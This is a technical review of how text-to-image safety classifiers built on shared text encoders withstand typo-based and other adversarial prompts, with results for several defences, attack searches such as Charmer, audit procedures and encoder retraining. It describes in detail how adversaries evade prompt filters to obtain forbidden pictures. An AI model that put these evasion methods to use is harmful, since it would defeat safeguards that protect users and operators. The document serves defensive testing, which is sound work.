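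Latent Guard did worse in an independent test by Wang and colleagues. For one attack method that both teams used, Liu and colleagues report 80.6% accuracy, but Wang and colleagues found that Latent Guard detected only 24.3% of the unsafe prompts. With no false alarms, that would give at most 62.1% accuracy on a balanced set. The results for another method agree much better. Wang and colleagues' detection rate of 77.5% and false-alarm rate of 14.0% correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 82%. The first gap may arise because every adversarial prompt in Liu and colleagues' test started from a concept on the list, while prompts from other sources may involve concepts that the list does not cover.

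Most of SafeGuider's tests also used prompts designed to evoke forbidden content. It missed 1.12% of optimised prompts from the collection used in its training and at most 0.46% of those from two other collections. Its highest miss rate, 5.48%, was for indirectly worded prompts. Optimised strings may be easy to recognise. Qi and colleagues measured the distance between sets of embeddings on a scale where identical sets score 0. Optimised strings scored 0.993 against benign captions, while indirectly worded prompts scored 0.496. A normal sentence with one typo would probably not stand out this way.

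### Adversaries who know the defence

A better test of movement away from a concept uses an adversary who knows how the classifier works and tries to evade it while keeping the forbidden content. Three teams ran such tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The middle column of the table gives the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier wrongly accepted, and the last column gives the rate of unsafe pictures.

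| Defence and test | Wrongly accepted | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGuider, existing adversarial prompts | 0.46% | 0.46% |
| SafeGuider, search aimed only at evasion | 7.34% | 0.98% |
| AEIOU, search using only the system's responses | 0% | 0% |
| AEIOU, search with a copy of the encoder | 78% | 28% to 31% |
| AEIOU, same search after retraining | 42% | 6% to 7% |
| PromptSafe, no attack | 0.87% | 6.25% |
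| PromptSafe, direct changes to the embedding | 30.37% | 11.00% |

SafeGuider's results fit the argument for sharing an encoder. When the search aimed only at evasion, 13.3% of the accepted prompts produced an unsafe picture, compared with 87.2% of the unmodified prompts without SafeGuider. Most prompts that escaped detection had lost their unsafe meaning. When the search aimed for both evasion and an unsafe picture, the harmful share peaked at 1.84%. The reported percentages fit a set of 218 prompts, so this peak is probably four prompts, and the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

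AEIOU's results show a much weaker link. The same search on an unprotected generator produced unsafe pictures for 75% of 100 prompts according to human judges and 79% according to a classifier. If evading AEIOU had no effect on the picture, a 78% acceptance rate would produce unsafe pictures for about 60% of the prompts. The actual share was about half that, which still means that many of the accepted prompts kept their unsafe content.

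The difference may come partly from the classifiers' inputs. AEIOU scores values inside the encoder that the image network never receives, while SafeGuider scores a vector that the image network does receive. But the teams also used different prompts, searches and judges, so the comparison cannot isolate that cause. It does show that a low success rate against one embedding classifier does not guarantee a low rate against another.

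Gaps in the training data evidently contributed to AEIOU's failures. Wang and colleagues added 25 successful adversarial prompts to its training set, counting each one 50 times, and the acceptance rate fell from 78% to 42%. They repeated only the same type of search, so the result does not show whether AEIOU also became more robust to other changes.

*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a trained vector to the prompt's embedding to steer the picture away from unsafe content. A gate, a three-layer head on a CLIP encoder, multiplies that vector by a score between 0 for benign prompts and 1 for unsafe ones, so the defence adjusts its strength instead of making a yes-or-no decision.

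To test the gate, the team altered the pooled embedding directly instead of searching for a prompt that would produce the change. This gives the adversary more freedom than a real user has. Sharing the text encoder offers no protection in this situation, because Stable Diffusion 1.4's image network uses the per-token vectors. Altering only the pooled embedding therefore makes the gate decide wrongly without changing the text's direct contribution to the image.

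The gate's accuracy on unsafe prompts fell from 99.13% to 69.63%, and its average score for them fell from 0.99 to 0.59. The high original scores therefore did not mean that the prompts were far from the decision boundary. Yet the share of unsafe pictures rose only from 6.25% to 11.00%, probably because the gate still applies more than half of the defence at a score of 0.59. The average score for harmless prompts also rose, from 0.07 to 0.34, and their pictures matched the text less well.

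PromptSafe did better in the team's other tests, which limited the adversary to actual text. Jing and colleagues wrote adversarial prompts with two existing methods, and PromptSafe produced unsafe pictures for 1.25% of one method's prompts and 0.42% of the other's. Neither method targeted PromptSafe's gate, so the rates may be low as much because the adversary was uninformed as because suitable text is hard to find.

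### The missing test with one or two character edits

None of these evaluations of Latent Guard, SafeGuider, AEIOU and PromptSafe limits the adversary to a fixed number of character edits. The closest is a search against AEIOU that used only the system's responses and replaced a few tokens in each of 100 prompts. None of the prompts got through, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Replacing tokens also differs from misspelling a word, and a search with access to the encoder might have found edits that this one missed.

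The case that typos can defeat a shared-encoder safety classifier therefore combines results from separate experiments.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One or two character edits cause a large embedding shift | Measured for CLIP on photo captions |
| The shift changes a decision based on the embedding | Measured for CLIP on news topics and reviews, inferred for safety |
| A safety classifier accepts an unsafe prompt after a targeted change | Measured with less restricted text for SafeGuider and AEIOU, and with direct changes to the embedding for PromptSafe |
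| The generator still draws the forbidden content | Measured for the same three defences, inferred for small edits |

The second step is the most uncertain. The news and review tests compared each text with a few pictures, so small differences in similarity could decide the result. A trained safety head may have wider margins. Researchers would have to measure how those margins vary across prompts to find out, because accuracy and AUC describe only how often the head is right and how well it ranks prompts.

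### Models fine-tuned from one ancestor

Research on image classifiers suggests that fine-tuning a private copy of a public encoder gives little protection against attacks on the public version. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) tested networks that developers had adapted from one pretrained model to related tasks. Altered images that fooled one of these networks were more likely to fool the others than to fool networks trained independently.

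*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) extends this with over 20,000 comparisons among vision models fine-tuned from public pretrained networks. An attacker who had only the public network's weights did significantly better than one who could only query the target model, and nearly as well as one with full access to it. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a longer work that appears to cover the same experiments, describes taking each fine-tuned model in turn as the target and using the other models fine-tuned from the same network to build attacks against it. Knowing the pretrained network's weights was about as useful as knowing all the other details of how the target had been trained.

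Attacks built from the ancestor's weights alone often shifted the target's decisions more than attacks built on the target itself. A plausible explanation is that an attack on the ancestor is designed to move the features as far as possible, while an attack on a finished classifier can stop once it crosses the nearest boundary. A large shift can cross the boundaries of many different heads. Searches for typos that minimise the similarity between CLIP embeddings also look for the largest shift.

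These studies altered pixels, and the results may not carry over fully to text. An attacker can change thousands of pixels slightly, but a short prompt allows only about 1,100 single-character edits, which leaves less room to find one that works on several models. However, fine-tuned copies usually keep the original tokenizer, so they all split a misspelled word into the same tokens. Fine-tuning for another task is also not designed to make a copy less sensitive to typos.

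Building the classifier on a separately trained encoder does not guarantee safety either. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes altered images that fooled classifiers built on a different encoder, even though the attacker did not know what data that encoder was trained on. In a comparison of seven older attack methods on six types of encoder, success rates ranged from about 7% to 52%, so success depends heavily on the method and the encoder.

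### Correlated errors between safety checks

Operators often combine several checks and hope that one will catch what another misses. For two checks A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

If two checks each miss 5% of forbidden prompts and their errors are independent, 0.25% of those prompts (1 in 400) get past both. If half of the prompts missed by the first check also get past the second, 2.5% (1 in 40) get past both. That is ten times as many, even though each check still misses only 5%. A shared encoder can cause this overlap because one damaging typo affects the input to both checks.

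Checks with separate encoders can also have correlated errors. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service detected 2.4% of the less explicit prompts from I2P, a collection of user-written image prompts, and 82.0% of a set of openly hateful prompts. Latent Guard detected 24.5% and 97.2%, respectively. Both did worse on the less explicit prompts, although Latent Guard uses CLIP embeddings and OpenAI's service is a separate commercial product.

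Multiplying the two filters' overall miss rates can greatly underestimate how often both miss the same prompt, even if their errors are independent within each collection. In an equal mixture of the two collections, OpenAI's service would miss 57.8% of the prompts and Latent Guard 39.1%. Multiplying those rates suggests that both would miss about 23%, but multiplying the rates within each collection and averaging the results gives 37%. Some of these misses may reflect a difference in policy, since an operator may choose to allow the milder I2P prompts. To estimate how much a second check adds, an operator needs both filters' decisions on every prompt, including the misspelled versions.

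## Testing the encoder and the classifier without running the generator

An operator can measure how often one or two typos change a safety classifier's decisions using only the text encoder, the classifier and a set of labelled prompts. A program encodes each prompt and many edited versions of it, then records how far each edit moves the embedding and the classifier's score. It can usually try every single-character edit, which gives an exact answer. There are far too many pairs of edits to try them all, so the program has to search for damaging ones and may miss some.

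### Labels and allowed edits

The operator first needs prompts labelled according to its own content policy. People should label them before the test, without knowing what the classifier decided, and they will often disagree. For *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected two independent labels for each of 980 Chinese texts. Agreement was only 0.333, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then settled the disagreements using written guidelines. Without that step, a test would count some labelling errors as classifier errors.

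The prompts should include forbidden requests, ordinary harmless ones and harmless ones close to the policy's boundary, such as descriptions of surgery or boxing.

The operator also has to decide which characters an edit may use, how many edits to allow, and whether edits must preserve the text's meaning. Researchers often write their own programs for the same kind of edit. According to *perturber* (2026), a tool that applies 68 standard changes to text, small differences between these programs make robustness figures hard to compare. The operator should therefore save the editing program with the results.

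The rule against creating new English words considerably reduces how far an edit can move the embedding. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for the single edit to each news text that moved its CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding the furthest, the average squared distance was 82.6 without the rule and 58.4 with it. A test program can try all edits and mark those that obey the rule, so the operator can report both results. The unrestricted result matters for forbidden prompts because an attacker doesn't have to follow the rule.

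People should also read a sample of the edits that changed a decision, to check that they can still recover the meaning. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang and colleagues showed two annotators 572 altered Chinese characters without any context, and 99% of their answers named the original character. For image prompts, readers who have not seen the original could write down what image they think each edited prompt describes.

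### What to record

The test program should use the same code as the live service, include any fixed text the service puts around the prompt, and handle padding in the same way. It classifies the unedited prompts first and then the edited ones.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of unedited prompts classified correctly | Performance without typos |
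| Margin | Gap between each unedited prompt's score and the threshold | How close decisions are to changing |
| Embedding shift | Average and largest shift over the edits, in the form of embedding that the classifier reads | Stability of the encoder |
| Random change rate | Share of randomly chosen edits that change the decision | Accidental typos |
| Adversarial accuracy | Share of prompts classified correctly before editing and after every edit tried | Deliberate edits |

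The random change rate and the adversarial accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 forbidden prompts, each with about 6,000 possible edits. For 30 of the prompts, 12 of the edits make the classifier allow the prompt, and for the other 70, none do. The classifier would be right on 99.9% of random edits, but its adversarial accuracy would be 70%.

Adversarial accuracy is the better guide to missed prompts, because people who ask for forbidden pictures may try many spellings. For false alarms, the random change rate is closer to what users experience, since users don't generally try to get harmless prompts blocked. The operator should report the two types of error separately.

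The program should save scores as well as decisions. For each prompt, the lowest and highest scores over all edits are enough to calculate the adversarial accuracy at any threshold. Suppose the classifier blocks prompts that score above 0.5, and the edits to a forbidden prompt score between 0.45 and 0.9. The prompt fails the test, but it would pass at a threshold of 0.4. The operator can then check how many more harmless prompts the lower threshold would block, without encoding anything again.

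Evaluators should also break down results by number of edits and prompt length. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) found that shorter texts were more fragile. News texts that stayed correctly classified under any single-character edit averaged 248 characters, compared with 221 for the others. For short film reviews, the averages were 110 and 93. A longer text has more places to edit, but each character usually contributes less to its meaning. Image prompts can be much shorter than news texts, so a test on news may overstate a classifier's robustness on prompts.

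Breaking down the results also makes each figure less certain. With 500 prompts and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 2.6 percentage points. If the prompts are split by length into three equal groups, it rises to about 4.6 points for each group.

### Checking every single edit

In a text of m characters, an edit can replace or delete any of the m characters, or insert one in any of the m + 1 gaps before, between and after them. That makes 2m + 1 positions. Let A be the number of available characters plus one, where the extra option stands for deletion. As Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, show, the number of edited versions is at most

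(2m + 1) × A

For a 60-character prompt and the 95 printable characters of basic English text, A is 96 and the limit is 121 × 96 = 11,616.

The true number is slightly lower because different edits can produce the same text. For example, adding a u before or after the u in "quiet" gives "quuiet". Removing duplicates leaves about 11,400 texts. CLIP's tokenizer also converts capitals to lower case, so 26 of the 95 characters add nothing new, and the limit falls to 121 × 70 = 8,470.

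The timing of Abad Rocamora and colleagues' fast search implies about 2,800 encodings per second for a small CLIP model on one graphics card. At that speed, a prompt that needs 11,616 encodings takes about 4 seconds, and 1,000 such prompts take a little over an hour. The classifier head adds little time.

Language-model encoders are much slower. If the time grew in proportion to size, one prompt would take about 26 minutes on FLUX.2 [dev]'s Mistral encoder, which is about 380 times as large as CLIP's. An operator could still check a hundred prompts in about two days on one card, or faster on several. If the encoder processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, the program can save time by reusing its calculations for the text before the edited character.

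For a second edit, the first may already have lengthened the text to 61 characters, which gives 123 positions. The limit is then

121 × 96 × 123 × 96 ≈ 137 million

At 2,800 encodings per second, that would take almost 14 hours for one prompt and more than a year and a half for 1,000.

In their certification study, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran this kind of exhaustive check on small classifiers that read text one character at a time. Some news texts had as many as 85,686 edited versions. The check took 15 to 29 seconds per news text on average, and 16 to 20 minutes per article in a collection of fake news. When it allowed two edits per text, it ran out of time on all four datasets.

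### Searching for two or more edits

Charmer, the search method that Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, saves time by choosing where to edit before choosing the character. It puts a test character in each position, measures the effect on the classifier, and then tries the whole alphabet only in the positions where the effect was largest. For a prompt of 60 characters, the first stage takes 121 encodings and the second takes 96 for each position kept. Charmer then makes the most damaging edit and, if the classifier's decision has not changed, repeats the search on the edited text.

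Charmer measures the effect of an attack by comparing the correct category's score with the highest score of any other category. For a safety classifier, the equivalent measure is the distance between its score and the decision threshold. This distance is a better target for the adversarial search than how far the embedding moves.

With one edit allowed, Charmer nearly matched the exhaustive check, and the two accuracies differed by at most 0.17 percentage points across twelve combinations of dataset and classifier design. But those classifiers processed single characters, whereas most text encoders first combine characters into tokens. With tokens, the effect of a test character in one position may predict the effect of other characters there less well. An operator can check this by running both methods on its own system with one edit.

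A close match at one edit does not guarantee a good search at two. Charmer keeps the best first edit and then searches for a second, so it can miss a pair of edits that do damage only in combination. The adversarial accuracy from a search is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. When there are too many edits to check, a lower bound requires a proof that covers all of them.

A weak search for adversarial edits makes the classifier look more robust than it is. On the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, an earlier typo-based attack overturned 17.7% of a language model's correct decisions. Charmer overturned 97.7%, with an average of about two edits.

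Narrow rules about which edits count can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Earlier researchers had tested a spelling defence under five restrictions, such as leaving the first and last letters of each word alone. When Charmer obeyed all five, it overturned under 1% of the correct decisions. Without the restriction to lower-case English letters, it overturned 98%, so the defence had seemed strong mainly because the test left out the characters it could not handle.

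Reusing edits found on another model is also a weak test. In the Charmer paper, Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that edits chosen for one model worked considerably less often on others. An operator should run the search on its own encoder and classifier, and repeat it whenever either changes.

If the measured accuracy rises as k grows, the search has missed edits that cause errors. The edits allowed at k = 2 include all those allowed at k = 1, so the true worst-case accuracy can only stay the same or fall as k increases.

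### News topics, caption retrieval and policy labels

Researchers often test encoders on public tasks because these tests need no sensitive prompts and anyone can repeat them. An encoder that is stable on one task may not be stable on another. The table gives Abad Rocamora and colleagues' accuracy figures for three encoders on two tasks, before any edit and after the worst single edit Charmer found.

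| Encoder | News topics, unedited | News topics, one edit | Film reviews, unedited | Film reviews, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.4% | 44.7% | 71.2% | 6.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 71.1% | 37.6% | 61.6% | 16.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 67.3% | 35.8% | 57.8% | 21.4% |

The smallest model was the most accurate after an edit on news topics and the largest was the least accurate, but the order was reversed on film reviews. An operator who chose an encoder by its result on one of these tasks could easily choose the wrong one for a content policy.

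The news test is more useful for comparing versions of the same encoder, for example before and after retraining. If accuracy on edited texts falls sharply after an update, something has probably gone wrong, but the test doesn't measure how many forbidden prompts the classifier now misses.

Caption retrieval is closer to image generation because captions resemble prompts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used it as a stand-in for filters that search a collection of pictures with a text query, and it is good evidence about those filters. Developers use CLIP this way to remove unwanted pictures from training data, and a misspelled query could leave some of them in.

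A retrieval test is weaker evidence about a classifier that compares one prompt's score with a fixed threshold, because retrieval depends only on the order of the pictures. Suppose a typo lowers a caption's similarity to the right photograph from 0.30 to 0.22, and its similarity to every other photograph from at most 0.25 to at most 0.18. The right photograph still ranks first, so the test records no error. But a filter whose score fell from 0.30 to 0.22 would change its decision if its threshold were 0.25.

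Estimating a particular classifier's error rate requires prompts labeled under the operator's policy. The estimate applies only to similar prompts and the current policy, so it no longer describes the system if users start writing much longer prompts or the operator adds a forbidden category. An operator that cannot publish its forbidden prompts can still publish results on a public task, so that outsiders can repeat that part of the test.

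### How recent benchmarks measure character noise

Recent benchmarks of moderation models use random or predetermined changes instead of searching for the worst one. *LionGuard 2* (2025) randomly changed capitals, punctuation and spelling to make five noisy copies of each text in a test set of Singlish, the English spoken in Singapore. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 87.1 to 85.6 for the LionGuard 2 classifier and from 64.0 to 52.2 for OpenAI's moderation service.

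The first LionGuard model's F1 score rose from 58.4 to 64.2 after noise was added to the texts. The noise is unlikely to have made harmful content easier to recognise. The model may instead have flagged more texts, catching more of the harmful ones but also raising more false alarms. Because an F1 score can hide such a shift, an operator should report misses and false alarms separately.

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang and colleagues altered Chinese characters but kept them readable to people, either by splitting a character into its visible parts or by substituting similar-looking symbols from other scripts. They asked 12 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to moderate the original and altered versions of the same texts. On the altered versions, the share of harmful texts that the models missed was 6.1 percentage points higher, and the share of other texts that they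 wrongly flagged was 4.7 points higher.

Overall accuracy in choosing among the benchmark's four labels fell by only 5.0 points, yet the models kept 75.7% of their originally correct decisions. Many other decisions must therefore have changed from wrong to right, so the drop in accuracy understates how unstable the models were. For example, if accuracy had started at 60%, the models would have lost 14.6 points through new errors and gained 9.6 through chance corrections. For comparison, CLIP kept about 60% of its correct decisions on news topics under a worst-case search.

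Wang and colleagues also found that changing the words that determine the label, such as an insult, did more damage than changing the rest of the text. To keep the comparison fair, they used a subset of 157 texts with equal numbers of alterable characters in both parts. An audit of image prompts could use the same design to test whether typos in "volcano" cause more wrong decisions than typos in "village".

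These figures are poor estimates of how a classifier attached to a text encoder would perform, though the method of comparing matched texts transfers better. The language models in *SinoGlyphBench* transcribed the text before judging it, while a classifier head receives only an embedding. Chinese characters can also be altered visually in ways that have no equivalent in English spelling.

### When to generate pictures

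A test without the generator can show that the classifier allows an edited prompt, but not whether the resulting picture would contain the forbidden content. The size of the embedding shift is only a rough guide to that, and it can mislead an operator who compares encoders, because the same cosine similarity seems to mean different things in different encoders. In the Stable Diffusion 1.5 tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, one edit gave the original CLIP encoder a cosine similarity of 0.56 and a picture score (the match with the original caption) of 27.5. For an encoder the team had retrained to resist typos, three edits gave a higher similarity of 0.60 but a lower picture score of 22.6.

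Measuring the per-token embeddings does not solve this problem. A typo that adds a token shifts the position of every later word, so comparing the two embeddings position by position exaggerates the change. The effect on the image also depends on the cross-attention weights, which can only be obtained by running the generator.

Running the full generator can also reveal effects that a test of the prompt classifier would miss. In the same tests, Stable Diffusion's image checker flagged 0.64% of the pictures generated from ordinary, unedited captions. That share rose to 0.96% after one edit, 2.16% after two and 2.70% after four. The searches for these edits only tried to move the embedding away from the original, not toward forbidden content. The figures may include false alarms, so someone would have to look at the flagged pictures to know how many were unsafe.

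An operator can measure the prompt classifier's false alarms without generating pictures, because a blocked user gets no picture. Pictures are also unnecessary if an exhaustive test finds no single edit that gets a forbidden prompt past the classifier. If some forbidden prompts do get through, the operator needs to run the generator on a sample of them to learn how many cause harm. Comparing a shared encoder with a separate one also requires running the generator on a sample of prompts, since the main argument for sharing is that content hidden from the classifier will be missing from the picture too.

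The sample can be as small as the one Zhuang and colleagues used, with 20 prompts and 10 pictures for each. An operator could generate pictures from edited prompts that its classifier wrongly allowed, and from the original prompts with the same random seeds. Without pictures from the original prompts, the operator could not tell whether the edit removed the forbidden content or the generator rarely drew it anyway.

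Testing more prompts is more informative than generating more pictures per prompt, because pictures from the same prompt tend to have similar results. If none of 60 prompts chosen at random from those the classifier wrongly allowed produces a forbidden picture, about 5% of the wrongly allowed prompts could still do so. If the classifier wrongly allows 10% of the edited forbidden prompts, then at most about 0.5% of edits of the kind sampled would both pass the classifier and produce a forbidden picture. Prompts where a small embedding shift changed the classifier's decision deserve extra attention, since they may keep more of the original meaning.

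The pictures should then go through the operator's image checker. Reviewers should record the results before and after this check, so that a strong image checker does not hide a weak prompt classifier. For content that is illegal to produce even in a test, the operator should treat every wrongly allowed prompt as harmful. To study how often edited prompts keep their meaning, the operator can use a harmless concept such as volcanoes instead.

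## Retraining the encoder to resist small edits

An operator whose tests turn up damaging typos can retrain the text encoder so that a misspelled prompt gets nearly the same embedding as the correct one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this for CLIP using LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning). They tested CLIP on classifying news by topic, using the most damaging single edit a search could find. With hardened text and image encoders, CLIP kept about four in five of its correct classifications, compared with three in five before hardening.

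Existing generators can use the retrained encoder without modification. But in a system with a safety classifier, the benefit depends on which components get the new encoder. Giving it only to the generator could let more forbidden pictures through.

### Staying close to the old embeddings

LEAF trains a copy of the original encoder. Let f₀ be the original, whose weights stay fixed, and f the copy. For each caption x, the program looks for an edited text x′ whose new embedding lies far from the original embedding of the correct caption. It then adjusts f to reduce that distance:

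minimise over f: Σ max ‖f₀(x) − f(x′)‖²

The sum runs over the training captions and the maximum over the texts within k edits of x. In the team's final models, those texts must also satisfy the rule against new English words. The objective needs no pictures or labels. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted it from FARE, an earlier method for hardening CLIP's image encoder against small pixel changes. Each objective involves only one encoder, so developers can harden the text and image encoders separately.

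Comparing f(x′) with f₀(x) rather than f(x) prevents the encoder from meeting the objective by giving every text the same embedding. It also keeps the embeddings close to those the generator was trained on. Struppek and colleagues give this compatibility as their reason for adapting an existing encoder. One trained from scratch would almost certainly produce different embeddings, and the image network would then need retraining too.

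A classifier head can keep working for the same reason. Suppose the head is linear and a prompt's safe distance is 0.3, meaning that the head's decision cannot change if the embedding shifts by less than that. If f(x′) lies within 0.3 of f₀(x) for every allowed edit, the old head gives every edited version the decision it used to give the unedited prompt. The unedited prompt also keeps its decision if its new embedding, f(x), lies within 0.3 of f₀(x).

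Actual training falls short of this ideal. On 100 news articles, the worst edit under the English-word rule moved the CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding by a root-mean-square distance of about 7.6 before training. After training, the distance from the original embedding was about 4.9. Training also moved the embeddings of unedited articles by about 2.6, which could change some decisions by a head with narrow margins. Image prompts may move less, because the training captions were much shorter than news articles. An operator should still repeat the test on correctly spelled prompts and adjust the threshold or retrain the head if necessary.

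The objective also covers only the pooled embedding. It doesn't directly constrain the per-token vectors that Stable Diffusion 1.5's image network uses, so a generator must be tested separately.

### Finding damaging edits during training

The encoder changes throughout training, so the program must keep finding new damaging edits. Charmer is too slow for this, because the number of texts it tries grows with the length of the sentence. LEAF uses a shorter search with two steps:

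1. Choose ρ random positions in the caption, try a space in each, and keep the position that increases the distance most.
2. Try ρ random characters in that position and keep the one that increases the distance most.

In "a striped umbrella", for example, a space inside "umbrella" may do more damage than one next to "a". The second step would then try letters and symbols at that point. If an edit breaks the rule against new English words, the program restores the previous text. The published algorithm inserts and replaces characters but does not delete them.

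With ρ = 50, the search encodes 100 edited texts per caption, whatever the caption's length, so the program can process a whole batch in two rounds. On a small CLIP model, the search took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 captions. Charmer-20, the thorough version of Charmer, took 118 seconds, and the fastest version took 15 seconds.

The shorter search barely reduced the benefit. After one pass through the training data, the model trained with LEAF classified 59.8% of news texts correctly under the worst single edit, compared with 60.2% for the one trained with Charmer-20.

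Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained their main models for 30 passes over 80,000 captions from DataComp-small, a public collection of captioned web images, with k = 1 and ρ = 50. At the speeds measured on the small model, the searches for these 18,750 batches would take about 17 hours with LEAF and almost 26 days with Charmer-20. The team retrained four text encoders, including both of those in SDXL, and needed only one graphics card for each.

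### Accuracy on news, reviews and retrieval

The table shows the results for CLIP ViT-L/14. The photographs come from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted by the object they show. CLIP classifies them by comparing each picture with texts such as "a photo of a cat", so changing the text encoder also affects this classification.

| Hardened encoders | News topics, unedited | News topics, one edit | Photographs, unedited |
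|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 44.7% | 76.4% |
| Image only | 78.7% | 44.5% | 74.7% |
| Text only | 73.9% | 60.1% | 73.4% |
| Both | 78.0% | 63.2% | 72.6% |

Most of the improvement under edits comes from the text encoder. Hardening the image encoder as well raises the result from 60.1% to 63.2%, but it also makes CLIP better at classifying the unedited articles. The image encoder matters here because the test represents each topic with a picture. A classifier head that uses only text embeddings wouldn't get that benefit.

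The hardened text encoder resists edits much less well on film reviews than on news. With both encoders hardened, accuracy on the SST-2 film reviews under one edit rose from 6.8% to 23.2%, while accuracy on unedited reviews was about 72%. One edit could therefore still reverse about two-thirds of the correct decisions. Given this gap, the 63% result on news can't be used to estimate how well a safety classifier would resist edits.

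Although training used single edits, the hardened model retrieved photographs better when captions had two. It ranked the matching photograph first for 40.2% of these captions, compared with 30.7% for the original model. On unedited captions, the figure fell slightly, from 49.1% to 48.7%.

The largest model tested on retrieval, OpenCLIP ViT-g/14, improved from 37.5% to 48.7% on captions with two edits but fell from 60.6% to 56.0% on unedited captions. An operator should therefore measure how much retraining lowers its own encoder's performance on unedited text.

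### When training edits change the meaning

Allowing edits that create new English words makes the encoder more resistant to edits but worse at distinguishing words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this on ViT-L/14, starting from a model with a hardened image encoder.

| Edits per caption in training | New English words | News topics, one edit | Photographs, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text training | Not applicable | 44.5% | 74.7% |
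| 1 | Excluded | 63.2% | 72.6% |
| 1 | Allowed | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| 2 | Excluded | 63.5% | 70.5% |
| 2 | Allowed | 67.8% | 53.3% |

With one edit, allowing new words adds 3 points on news but subtracts 7 on photographs. With two edits, it adds 4 and subtracts 17. The likely reason is that such edits teach the encoder to confuse different words, such as "bear" and "beer". The team plotted the embeddings of ten object names and found that they moved closer together as the search became stronger and used more edits.

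A safety classifier built on such an encoder could have the same problem. If a policy banned pictures of bears, the classifier might start blocking requests for pictures of beer. An operator who retrains an encoder should therefore test it with harmless words that are spelled like forbidden ones.

Training on random typos accounts for more than half of the improvement. With ρ = 1, the program makes one random edit instead of searching. Under the rule against new words, this raised accuracy on edited news texts from 44.5% to 54.4% and left accuracy on photographs at 74.7%. Searching with ρ = 50 raised accuracy on the edited texts by another 9 points but lowered accuracy on photographs by 2 points.

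### Stable Diffusion with the hardened encoder

The team put the hardened encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL without retraining the image networks. On unedited captions, the average picture score fell from 31.5 to 31.0 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 31.9 to 31.8 for SDXL. The image networks could therefore use the new embeddings with little loss.

Hardening the encoder improved the pooled embedding under edits much more than it improved the pictures. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the worst single edit found left a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the hardened encoder, compared with 0.56 with the original, but the picture score rose only from 27.5 to 28.0. With two edits, the picture score rose more, from 23.0 to 25.2. With three edits, the hardened encoder scored about the same as the original did with two. For SDXL, hardening raised the score under two edits from 24.7 to 27.1.

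The gain in image generation may be modest because LEAF's objective covers only the pooled embedding. An objective that compares per-token vectors might help, but it would have to handle edits that change the number of tokens.

An appendix also reports how often Stable Diffusion 1.5's image checker flagged pictures made from COCO captions. The appendix includes *Safe-CLIP* (2023), a version of CLIP retrained to be less sensitive to unsafe text and images.

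| Edits | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64% | 0.44% | 0.46% |
| 1 | 0.96% | 0.48% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 2.16% | 1.08% | 0.62% |
| 3 | 2.52% | 1.10% | 1.26% |
| 4 | 2.70% | 1.56% | 1.44% |

LEAF had a lower rate than Safe-CLIP only at two and four edits. The difference at four edits is small enough to be chance. It amounts to six pictures if the test used all 5,000 captions in the COCO validation set.

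These counts come from ordinary captions, so they do not measure how LEAF handles a forbidden request. LEAF's objective preserves the original embedding of correct text, so a correctly spelled forbidden prompt should produce much the same picture as before.

### Which components should get the hardened encoder

Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not combine the hardened encoder with a trained prompt classifier, so its effect on a whole safety system can only be inferred. Hardening can change both how many edited forbidden prompts the classifier allows and how often the generator still draws their content. The table uses invented numbers to show the combined effect of these changes.

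| Hardened encoder in | Edited prompts allowed | Content still drawn, if allowed | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Classifier only | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Generator only | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Both | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |

If only the classifier gets the hardened encoder, it should recognise "volcano" in more misspelled prompts and block them. Some of those blocks will be unnecessary, because the generator's old encoder would have missed the word anyway. The operator also has to encode each prompt twice, which removes the main saving from sharing an encoder. Some edits may mislead the hardened encoder but not the original, so the prompts that the classifier allows may produce a volcano more often.

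Hardening only the generator is the most worrying case. The classifier makes the same mistakes as before, but the generator now correctly interprets more of the misspelled prompts that get past it, so the harmful share in the table rises from 2% to 5%. The higher picture scores under edits support this concern because they show that a hardened generator follows the original caption more closely, but they don't show how large the effect would be on prompts that evade a filter.

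An operator could create this situation by accident. The hardened encoders are public and fit into existing generators, so a team working on image quality might install one to handle users' typos better. If the prompt filter runs as a separate service with its own copy of the original CLIP, the filter will keep using the original encoder.

If the classifier and the generator both use the retrained encoder, each prompt still needs to be encoded only once. The classifier should allow fewer edited prompts, but the generator may draw the harmful content more often from those it does allow. In the example, the harmful share falls as long as the generator draws the content for fewer than half of the allowed prompts. The actual result depends on the classifier head and the image network, so the operator needs to generate pictures from a sample of wrongly allowed prompts before and after the change.

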